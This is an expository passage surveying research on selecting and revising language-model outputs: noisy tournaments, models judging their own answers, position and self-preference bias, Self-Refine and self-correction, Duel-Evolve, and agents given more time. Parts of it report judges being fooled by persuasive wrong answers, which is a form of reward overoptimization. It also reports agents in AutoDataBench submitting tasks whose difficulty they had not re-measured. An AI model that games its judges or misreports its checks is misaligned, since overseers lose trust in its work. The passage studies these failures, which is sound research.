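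In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how many comparisons it takes to find the largest of *N* items when each comparison is wrong with some fixed probability. The obvious method is to repeat every comparison enough times to make an error anywhere unlikely, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to *N* · log(*N*/*Q*) for a failure probability *Q*.

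They proved that a number of comparisons proportional to *N* · log(1/*Q*) is enough. One of their methods resembles the NBA playoffs. Each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Later rounds have more games per match but far fewer matches, so the total is only about 3*N* games. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a suitable constant makes the failure probability as small as desired. Putting all the items in order requires about *N* · log(*N*/*Q*) comparisons, so a full ranking wastes effort if one only wants the winner.

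The same schedule helps in the earlier example, with 32 candidates, 10 percent of them correct on average, and a judge who is right 70 percent of the time.

| Comparisons per match in rounds 1 to 5 | Total comparisons | Chance of a correct winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 93 | 59% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 83 | 67% |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 279 | 83% |
| 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 249 | 88% |

If a correct candidate loses in the first round, another correct one may still win the tournament, but if it loses to an incorrect one in the final, the tournament fails. Repeating the final comparison also takes little compute, because it is only one match.

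Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out the constant in this result. When comparisons are wrong with probability *p* and the allowed failure probability *δ* is small, finding the largest of *n* items takes about

*n* · ln(1/*δ*) / ((1 − 2*p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*))

comparisons on average, and no method can do much better in the worst case. For 30 items, a 30 percent error rate and a 10 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 204. That is a rough figure, because the formula is exact only as *δ* approaches zero, but it is about an eighth of 1,682. If the error rate rises to 40 percent, the number roughly quadruples.

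Their method uses the results so far to decide what to compare next. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, an earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes such adaptive methods from those that fix every comparison in advance. The method first finds the maximum of a small random sample of items. It then compares every item with that maximum and keeps only those that appear larger. Few items survive, so a careful tournament among them adds little to the total number of comparisons.

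The method also stops repeating a comparison once the result is clear. Suppose the judge picks the better candidate 70 percent of the time and the program stops when one candidate leads by six votes. The better candidate wins more than 99 percent of the time, after about 15 comparisons on average. A vote with a fixed number of comparisons would need 31 to be equally reliable, because it continues even when one candidate is far ahead.

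Stopping on a lead has a drawback for tasks like writing. If two openings are equally good and the judge prefers each half the time, reaching a lead of six takes 36 comparisons on average. The program would make the most comparisons on the pairs where the choice matters least, so it makes sense to cap the number of comparisons and pick either opening if the cap is reached.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

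All these methods assume that repeating a comparison gives new information. But if a judge prefers the wrong opening because she misread it, or a model prefers it because it is longer, each may make the same mistake every time. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the extreme case in which the judge's answer for each pair never changes. Each answer is right with some probability above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent.

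No method can then reliably recover the true order, because the order of two neighboring items has to be decided from a single unreliable answer. Braverman and Mossel looked for the order that contradicts the fewest answers and proved that, with high probability, it places every item within a constant times log *n* of its true position. The constant in their proof is too large to give a useful limit for 500 candidates, but the result shows that comparisons with many opponents can partly make up for the lack of repeats.

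Suppose a judge compares every pair among 30 openings, is right about 70 percent of the pairs, and never changes her mind about any of them. The best opening wins 20.3 of its 29 comparisons on average, and the tenth best wins 16.7. Each total typically varies by about 2.5 due to chance, so the opening with the most wins will usually be one of the better ones but often not the best, which may be good enough for an essay.

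The judge's errors may not be independent, though. If the judge always prefers longer answers, a long wrong answer will win many comparisons, and comparing it with more answers will make it look even stronger. Repeating the same comparison can also make the result worse. If the judge picks the wrong answer in a particular pair 60 percent of the time, the majority vote of 15 repeats will be wrong 79 percent of the time.

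Using different judges is more promising than repeating a comparison with the same one. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, because a model's preference can depend on which candidate comes first. They also split the comparisons between Llama and Qwen, and with more candidates the mixture became more accurate than either model alone. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead decides each knockout match by a vote among verifiers that each judge a different aspect of the candidates. With *m* verifiers, a tournament takes *m*(*N* − 1) comparisons, the same as repeating each comparison *m* times with one judge. The extra votes help more if the verifiers make different mistakes, but if they all favor longer answers, a long wrong answer can still win.

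## How reliable a model is as judge of its own candidates

A knockout tournament reliably finds a correct answer only if the judge usually prefers correct candidates to incorrect ones. When one model both generates and judges the candidates, whatever made it write a wrong answer may also make it prefer that answer.

### Choosing among its own answers

People often find it easier to recognize a good solution than to produce one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether this is true of language models. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the one it considered best. The researchers compared that pick's score with that of an answer chosen at random from the same set. If a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, the two scores should be about equal.

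In 54 of 56 experiments on math problems, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, with models up to GPT-4 Turbo, the model's pick from its own answers was not significantly better than a random one. Using the model's pick instead of a random one raised Llama 2 70B's score on math problems from 44 to 46 percent, but lowered the smallest Llama 2 model's score on trivia from 37 to 20 percent.

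A gain that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Llama 3 70B did slightly better on all four tasks when it chose among its own answers, though never by much more than a point. These models could probably judge their own answers a little, but not well enough to be useful.

Newer models can do better, at least when they have specific things to look for. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Hannah Guan and Yilun Du ran knockout tournaments among eight candidate answers. Five verifiers, all the same model with different instructions, voted on each match. One instruction, for example, was to look for calculation errors, and another was to compare the logic of the two solutions. When GPT-5-mini judged its own answers this way, it solved 35 percent of the problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest, compared with 26 percent for a majority vote among its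 eight answers. The tournaments beat majority voting on all five tasks for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The judge's instructions seem to matter a great deal. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to complete the last move of a chess game legally, and GPT-5-mini judged the candidates. A single answer was legal 57 percent of the time. A knockout that asked the judge only which solution was better raised this to 59 percent, and asking that question five times per match raised it to 62 percent. Asking about five different aspects instead raised it to 70 percent.

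So a modern model given only a general request to pick the better answer may still gain very little. But better instructions probably don't explain all of the improvement since 2024, because Jiang and colleagues also added examples and step-by-step reasoning to their prompts, and neither helped.

### Position and style

Models often prefer a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. When GPT-5-mini compared GPT-5.2's answers to the Harvard–MIT problems, it chose the first answer only 35 percent of the time. When it compared answers to the same problems by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it chose the first answer 68 percent of the time. Because the bias changed direction, a fixed correction for position wouldn't work. Guan and Du instead show each pair in both orders and keep the verdict only if it is the same both times.

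Showing the judge both orders doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose position decides 30 percent of matches and the judge is right in 90 percent of the rest. If it sees one order, chosen at random, it is right 78 percent of the time. Showing both orders and tossing a coin when the verdicts conflict also gives 78 percent. But with both orders, the program can identify the verdicts that depended on position and leave them out of a vote.

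Models may also favor their own writing, as Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. Three models wrote 435 proofs for competition problems, and experts marked each proof out of 7. The same models then marked the proofs. The table gives the average difference between a model's marks and the experts'.

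| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points, but this may not all be favoritism. DeepSeek-R1 overmarked Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own, so Gemini's proofs may look better than they are. After subtracting each judge's average overmarking and the average overmarking of each model's proofs, the remaining bonus for a model's own work is 0.36 points for Gemini, 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.18 for o3. These differences are small and could partly be noise.

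A model that overrates all its own candidates by the same amount will still rank them correctly, just as Ruth kept her better opening when she overrated both by 30 points. Overrating matters when the candidates come from different models, or when some are more typical of the model than others. A model that often opens essays with a remark about the centuries may write many such openings and then choose one of them as the best.

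### Mistakes the generator and the judge share

Suppose the library stopped opening on Sundays in 2011, but the model has learned that this happened in 2009. It writes 2009 in seven of eight essays, and when it judges them, it marks down the only essay with the right year. Repeating the comparison won't help. The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's study had the same problem when they checked their answers to logic puzzles using the same wrong rule they had used to solve them.

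Ma and colleagues found that, on problems o3 could not solve well itself, it overmarked proofs by an average of 1.4 points when it had no reference solution. It gave one proof 7 out of 7 and described it as essentially correct. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, it identified a false key inequality in the same proof and gave it 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs whose marks differed most with and without this material, and found that 80 percent combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

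The aspect-wise tournaments suggest something similar. The table shows the results when GPT-5.2 generated 16 candidates per problem and GPT-5-mini judged them.

| Task | At least one correct candidate | Correct winner | Share of available correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 87% | 85% | 98% |
| Harvard–MIT contest | 43% | 42% | 97% |
| Legal chess moves | 81% | 72% | 89% |
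| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 15% | 55% |

The judge almost always found a correct answer to a contest problem when the candidates included one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it missed the correct answer nearly half the time. GPT-5-mini may know too little about those subjects to recognize a good answer. But the questions were multiple-choice, so some correct candidates were probably lucky guesses with bad reasoning, which a judge would have had no good reason to prefer.

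On the first three tasks, most failures happened because the model never produced a correct answer. A better judge could not have fixed those.

### When more candidates make the result worse

More candidates give a model more chances to find a right answer, but also more chances to produce a wrong answer that fools the judge. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers to a problem are right and 69 percent are wrong in ways the judge notices. The remaining 1 percent are wrong but so persuasive that the judge prefers them to everything else. The judge then picks a right answer only if there is at least one among the candidates and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability

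0.99^*N* − 0.69^*N*.

| Candidates | At least one right answer | Judge picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 0.7% |

The best number of candidates is 10. With more than about 120, the model would do better to give its first answer.

In an ordinary test, this judge is right in 98.6 percent of comparisons between a random right answer and a random wrong one, because only 1 in 70 wrong answers fools her. The tournament still fails because it selects for the wrong answers that fool her. The guarantee for knockouts doesn't apply, because it requires the judge to be right more often than not about every pair of a right and a wrong answer, and she is always wrong when the wrong answer is persuasive.

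In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to pick the best of many solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then fell. Cobbe's team suggested that the larger searches had started to find wrong solutions that the model rated highly.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect more systematically. They used one large judge model in place of human opinion, trained other judges to imitate it, and used the imitations to select outputs. They found that the gain according to the original judge followed the formula

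gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*).

Here *α* measures how useful the imitation judge is at first, and *β* measures how quickly its errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*). For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, it peaks at about 150 candidates.

Recent experiments with models as judges have mostly used too few candidates to show such a decline clearly. Guan and Du tried up to 16, and their method's results generally kept improving. Ma and colleagues saw signs of decline within 16 candidates for some selection methods, but they used only 29 problems, so the decline could be due to chance.

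More candidates can help even when the judge is imperfect. Suppose the quality of a model's openings and the judge's errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated. Then more candidates always help, but the gain is what a perfect judge would give multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If that correlation is 0.5, the best of 32 openings has an expected score of 60, compared with 71 for a perfect judge. A perfect judge would reach 60 with 4 candidates, and the imperfect one would need more than 30,000 to reach 71. Quality declines with more candidates when the judge occasionally makes errors far larger than a bell curve would produce, such as giving top marks to any essay that is long enough.

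### Comparing and scoring

In the main experiments with aspect-wise tournaments, three models each generated eight candidates per problem on five tasks. The tournament gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, where majority voting was right 99.0 percent of the time and the tournament 98.7 percent. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.2 on four of the tasks.

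| Selection method | AIME | Harvard–MIT contest | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66 | 27 | 12 | 53 |
| Scores from a trained judge | 68 | 30 | 12 | 58 |
| Yes-or-no approval on five aspects | 78 | 37 | 13 | 62 |
| General comparison, five per match | 69 | 31 | 11 | 62 |
| Comparison on five aspects | 83 | 40 | 15 | 70 |

When the verifiers looked at the same aspects, comparing candidates worked better than approving or rejecting each one. Guan and Du tested this difference for the two stronger models, and it was statistically significant in 7 of 10 cases. But general comparisons did worse than yes-or-no approval on specific aspects in 9 of the same 10 cases, so comparison alone doesn't explain why the tournament did better.

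The aspects also let users decide what "better" means. When the researchers added a verifier that preferred shorter solutions and gave it three votes, the winning solutions to AIME problems became 13 to 16 percent shorter. This added at most three wrong answers in any setting.

Ma and colleagues got the opposite result on mathematical proofs. Their system, ProofGrader, scores each proof separately from 0 to 7 by running o3 five times and taking the median. They tested it on 29 competition problems with 16 proofs each, all written by o3. The proofs it picked had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" and 4.62 for a perfect judge. ProofGrader also picked better proofs than knockout and round-robin tournaments between proofs did.

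However, ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem, and Ma and colleagues don't say whether the judges in their tournaments had them too. If they didn't, the experiment shows mainly that these materials help. Without them, o3's marks were off by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced the error to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96.

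The two studies also compared tournaments against different kinds of scoring. Five yes-or-no approvals can give only six totals, so many candidates tie, and ties are broken at random. ProofGrader's scale can separate a nearly complete proof from a complete one. It also takes more work than a knockout, needing 80 marks for 16 proofs, while a knockout with one comparison per match needs 15 comparisons. A round robin needs 120 comparisons.

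In both studies, the judge in the winning method was told what to look for. That seems to matter more than whether the judge compares candidates or scores them. A fairer test would give both judges the same marking scheme, fine quality scale and number of calls, which neither study did.

Even ProofGrader penalized proofs that began with a failed approach and then restarted correctly. It also sometimes gave high marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false claim. A marking scheme can therefore lead the judge to overrate flawed proofs, and a search through many candidates might find one.

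### Judging writing

An essay about a library has no answer key, and general-purpose models have been poor judges of writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu combined five sets of human preferences into a test with 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Most of the models they tried barely beat random guessing, including some that were very good at reasoning tasks.

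A judge trained on professional writers' edits to AI-generated text agreed with human preferences 74 percent of the time. An edited paragraph is usually better than the original, so each edit provides a comparison between two versions of the same content.

The researchers also generated several revisions of a draft and had the judge choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the writing it selected 66 percent of the time, and 72 percent when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point. So a model can learn something about what experts like in writing, though even this judge would often choose the wrong opening for Ruth's essay. Some of the disagreement may arise because good writers don't always agree with each other.

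### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge for a similar reason: nobody knows how a project will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart.

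Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. On the 92 selected pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher's scores would agree with the chosen labels 77 percent of the time. They combined scores from different people for this estimate because often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs that someone else had scored in full, agreement was 83 percent.

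The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. These scores are very close to what coin tosses would produce. Over 92 pairs, a judge who tosses a coin each time has an expected score of 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 such judges would score about 60 percent on average and the worst about 40.

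Fable 5 may still have some real ability to judge proposals. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when comparing proposals and from 46 to 58 percent when rating them one at a time, so comparing gave it little or no advantage. It also got 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

Best-of-N, however, requires choosing between candidates for the same task, and models did worse on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Changing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

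A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores and might also change which proposals the researchers preferred.

General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both performed near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error was about 10 points for each model, so the test can't reliably show which models are better at the task.

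Models look much stronger when their research judgment is measured by results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded them, ran them and reported the results. To reach the same score, the best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

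These results are compatible. In *TasteVal*, a model sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can recover from a bad idea. In *TASTE*, it has to judge a plan that nobody has tried.

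## Revising a single piece of work, by people and by models

Rejecting a draft because of one bad sentence discards its good sentences too, while revising it replaces only the bad one. Revision can save a lot of work, but the new version also keeps every mistake that nobody noticed.

### Repairing a draft or starting again

Suppose an essay has 20 sentences, and each sentence a model writes has an 80 percent chance of being good, regardless of the others. Only about 1.2 percent of its essays will have no bad sentences, so it will write 87 essays on average, or about 1,700 sentences, to get one. A writer with the same success rate who can spot the bad sentences and rewrites only those will write about 25 sentences on average.

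This assumes that the writer finds every fault, which people often fail to do, and that each fault is confined to one sentence. If Ruth's essay argues that Sunday opening would save the town money when it would cost money, better sentences won't help. A fresh draft gives her another chance to choose a good argument. If 30 percent of a model's drafts have a workable argument, four drafts have a 76 percent chance of including at least one that does.

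It therefore makes sense to choose the best of several drafts before revising it. Ruth did this when she revised the draft with the locked door after picking it over the one with the boy in the bus shelter.

### Draft, critique, rewrite

Researchers had a plausible reason to expect models to benefit from revising their own work, because recognizing errors may be easier than avoiding them. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* connects this hypothesis to the research on self-correction. In the simplest version, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, critiques it, and rewrites it using the critique. The software keeps all earlier drafts and critiques in the context and stops after at most four rounds.

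The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

| Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Grade-school math | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Across seven tasks and three models, the average improvement was about 20 points, but that average combines different measures. For conversation, each version's score is the share of comparisons it won, so two equally good versions would have scored 50 each. The revised replies won about three times out of four, but this doesn't show how much better they were. The best of four unrevised drafts, chosen by a perfect judge, would beat a single draft slightly more often.

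Madaan and colleagues tested whether the extra drafts alone explained the gain. They compared ChatGPT's revised output with four fresh outputs, and people still preferred the revised one to all four.

The quality of the critique mattered a lot. When ChatGPT rewrote passages to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43 with specific criticism and 31 with general criticism, and failed completely with none. The researchers also read 35 failed revisions. The critique suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent. In the other 6 percent, the model carried out good advice badly. As with the younger students in Scardamalia and Bereiter's experiment, counting the model's corrections would understate its trouble with diagnosis.

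Most of the benefit came in the first round of revision. The average score of three models at making programs faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in that round, and by less than a point in each of the next two.

In math, revision changed almost nothing because the critiques rarely included any suggestions. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of its solutions.

### When a second look makes an answer worse

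In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues argued that some of the reported gains had come from help the model wouldn't normally have. In the task with 30 concepts, the instructions for revising were more informative than those for the first draft. When they put the fuller instructions in the first request, the model used 82 percent of the concepts in its first draft, and revision lowered this to 75 percent.

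Other experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The next table compares results with and without that help, after up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised alone | Revised until correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
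| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each test, so its two-point drop on the common-sense test is a difference of four questions and means little. Its drop on the math test was larger, at 13 questions.

GPT-3.5's rise to 89.7 percent in common sense could come mostly from eliminating wrong options rather than from successful revision. Each question has five options, so ruling out each wrong first choice and then guessing twice at random among the rest would fix half of the model's errors and bring it to 87.9 percent.

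A little algebra shows why revision can easily do harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, *f* the chance that the round fixes a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. The share right afterward is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. This means (1 − *a*)*f* must be larger than *ah*, where *a* is the share of answers that are right before revision, *f* is the chance of fixing a wrong answer, and *h* is the chance of spoiling a right one. For a model that is right half the time, *f* only has to be larger than *h*. GPT-4 was right 95.5 percent of the time in math, so *f* would have had to be more than 21 times as large as *h*.

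If a model corrects a constant share *f* of its wrong answers in each round of revision and changes a constant share *h* of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy moves toward *f*/(*f* + *h*), wherever it started. With *f* at 20 percent and *h* at 5 percent, that limit is 80 percent. A model that starts at 60 percent rises to 65, 69 and 72 percent over three rounds, while one that starts at 90 percent falls to 88, 86 and 84 percent.

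A reliable outside check changes this, because the model can stop as soon as an answer passes. Then *h* is zero, and each round removes the same proportion of the remaining failures, as each extra candidate does in repeated sampling. This is one reason revision works much better for programs that a computer can test than for essays.

Even when revision helps, generating new answers may help more. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's answers to math problems. The method reached 83.0 percent accuracy using nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

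### Training a model to revise

These early experiments relied on instructions alone. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to improve on their previous attempts. A model made several attempts in a row at a math problem. At each step, the researchers obtained a better next attempt, either from a stronger model or by picking the best of 16 from the model itself. They then trained the model to produce the better attempt after seeing its earlier ones, so it practiced correcting its own mistakes.

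After two rounds of training with a stronger model's help, the small model Llama 2 7B solved 37.3 percent of grade-school problems on its first attempt. A majority vote among five independent attempts raised this to 51.0 percent. When the model made the five attempts in sequence and could see its earlier ones, the vote reached 55.0 percent. The model had therefore learned to revise in a way that helped more than independent sampling, although sequential attempts take longer because they can't run at the same time.

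The result reversed when there was no stronger model to learn from. After one round of training on its own best attempts, Llama 3 8B reached 73.8 percent with five attempts in sequence and 80.7 percent with five independent ones. Qu and colleagues expected more rounds to help but didn't have the computing power to try them.

They also found that merely asking GPT-3.5 to revise its answers over three rounds still lowered its accuracy on the same kind of problems from 66.4 to 61.0 percent.

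### Checking inside one answer

Self-Refine needs software that prompts the model for a critique and then a rewrite. A current reasoning model does much of this critiquing and rewriting in the text it generates before its answer. It can't erase what it has written, so it corrects an earlier step by adding a correction and continuing from there. The mistake stays in the context and may still affect what follows.

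The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model could learn this habit without worked examples of it. DeepSeek trained the model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a required format. During training, the model's reasoning got longer, and it began to reconsider its earlier steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with one answer per problem.

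Rewarding final answers probably helps because it favors checks that fix more answers than they spoil, which should raise *f* relative to *h* in the formula above. But the training may also have improved the model's mathematics in other ways, so the 55-point gain doesn't measure how much checking helps.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *s1* (2025). Whenever their model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised accuracy on the same contest from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Forcing the model to continue more often eventually stopped helping.

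Longer reasoning also seemed to help Claude Fable 5 compare research proposals in *TASTE*. Neither experiment separates checking from the other things a model can do when it reasons for longer, such as trying a second method. Checking probably helps most when the model can test a step, as in arithmetic, and least when it has learned a wrong fact and has nothing to compare it with.

Selecting among a model's answers can still help when the model reasons within each one. A majority vote among 64 answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 71.0 to 86.7 percent.

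### Making new candidates from the winners

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines selection and revision. One model writes candidates, compares them, uses the winners to write new candidates, and then compares those too. A knockout tournament only selects from the candidates it started with.

The procedure starts with a set of independent candidates and repeats three steps.

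1. *Estimate.* A program fits the Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons so far. Each candidate gets an estimated quality and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. *Compare.* The program picks promising pairs, and the model judges each pair twice, once in each order. The program discards the result if the two verdicts disagree.
3. *Rewrite.* The program picks several good candidates as parents. The model reads them with their estimated scores, looks for their flaws, and writes new candidates that are meant to improve on them.

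The program uses Thompson sampling to pick pairs and parents. It draws a random score for each candidate from a bell curve centered on its estimated quality, with a width that reflects the uncertainty, and takes the candidates with the highest draws. Suppose candidate A has an estimated quality of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Candidate B's estimate is only 0.6, but its standard deviation is 0.6 because the judge has rarely seen it. B will get a higher draw than A about 26 percent of the time, so the program will keep testing it. A candidate with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 will almost never get a higher draw than A, so the program will soon stop comparing it.

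The program also reserves some parent slots for recent candidates whose quality is still uncertain. Otherwise an early favorite could supply nearly all the parents before the judge had properly tested anything else.

Combining drafts reduces the main weakness of revising only one. If one parent draft has a bad argument, another may have a better one, and the model can combine that argument with a useful detail from the first. Ruth does something similar if she moves the boy with his homework to the locked door.

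Karlekar and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 multiple-choice math problems with Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In each round, or generation, the model read 6 parents and wrote 12 new candidates. Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first 10 generations and reached 94 percent by generation 64. Every other method tested finished more than 20 points lower, including majority voting, worked examples, best-of-N with the same kind of comparisons, and a method that revises a single current favorite.

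On 99 programming problems, a larger Gemma model with 40 new candidates per generation solved 37 percent. That was over 12 percentage points more than the other methods that revise repeatedly, but best-of-N did comparatively well. The researchers used a higher temperature for programming because the model kept writing duplicates, and they think the extra variety helped best-of-N.

The procedure used a lot of computation. Ten generations on a math problem produce 120 new candidates, and the full 150 produce 1,800, not counting the computation for comparisons. Karlekar and colleagues don't say how many candidates best-of-N had, so their results don't show which method is better with the same amount of computation. Best-of-N is flat in their graphs because it has no generations, so the flat line doesn't show whether more candidates would have helped.

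On the programming problems, the model also received each program's results on a few public tests, both when it judged programs and when it rewrote them. It received no outside feedback on the math problems, so the rise to 94 percent there is better evidence that a model's own comparisons can guide revision.

A biased judge could do more damage here than in a tournament, because a wrong answer that wins its comparisons becomes a parent of the next generation. For math, the judge was told to choose the candidate with the most convincing reasoning, so a convincing wrong answer could win. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that the method amplifies such biases and expect the problem to be worse in creative writing, which they didn't test.

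### More time on the same task

People often get much more out of a longer session because they can test something, learn from the result and change their plan. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared 61 human experts with AI agents in *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running programs and reading the results. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours.

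Each expert attempt lasted eight hours at most, and the longer totals combined separate attempts. The experts' gain between 2 and 8 hours could therefore come from revision and learning, but their gain between 8 and 32 hours came from selecting the best of several attempts. So the results don't show that people keep improving for 32 hours while agents run out of ideas. Experts probably differ from one another more than runs of the same agent do, which makes selecting among them more useful.

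The agents in *RE-Bench* used models from 2024, so the crossing point is weak evidence about current models. In *TasteVal*, the best current models used experiments more efficiently than the experts did.

More recent agents don't always benefit from more time either. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench, which mixes search, programming, reasoning and tool use. The researchers tested five models from 2025, prompting any agent that tried to finish early to keep working until its context reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell, but for some models it fluctuated or fell from the start.

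Extra work on search tasks improved Qwen3-235B's results only up to a point. Each increase in context from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens brought a statistically significant gain, but the increase to 128,000 did not.

Li and colleagues found that agents given more time often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly with less. Part of this may be chance, since each longer run started again from the question and could have taken a different path. But the result also fits the formula for revision. An agent that already has the right answer can only keep it or replace it with a wrong one, so forcing every agent to continue will do more harm when more of the answers are already right.

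Asking the agent to summarize its progress before each turn, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, changed its scores, but they still leveled off or fell. The GPT-5 feedback raised them the most, especially in programming.

Drawing four separate attempts instead of one raised coverage by about half on average, but the agents couldn't reliably pick the correct attempt. In some cases, their choices got worse as the number of attempts grew.

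Extra time helped much more in *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) because agents could get feedback. They had to write new tasks for training another model, called the target. To be neither too easy nor too hard, a task had to be one that the target solved between one and four times out of six. An agent has to run the target on a draft of the task, change the draft and run the target again, because it can't work out the difficulty just by thinking.

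The best agent, kimi-k3, scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, improving in all three fields tested. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning-effort setting, so Luo and colleagues claim only that the score improved, not that the extra time alone tripled it.

The agents often used the available feedback poorly. Some ran the target once, made a large change and submitted the new version without running the target again, so they had measured only the earlier version's difficulty.

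The longer sessions produced more usable tasks, but each one took about as much work as before.

| kimi-k3 | 45-minute limit | 180-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per session | 46 minutes | 139 minutes |
| Average cost per session | $2.23 | $7.62 |
| Time per usable task | 244 minutes | 230 minutes |
| Cost per usable task | $11.88 | $12.62 |

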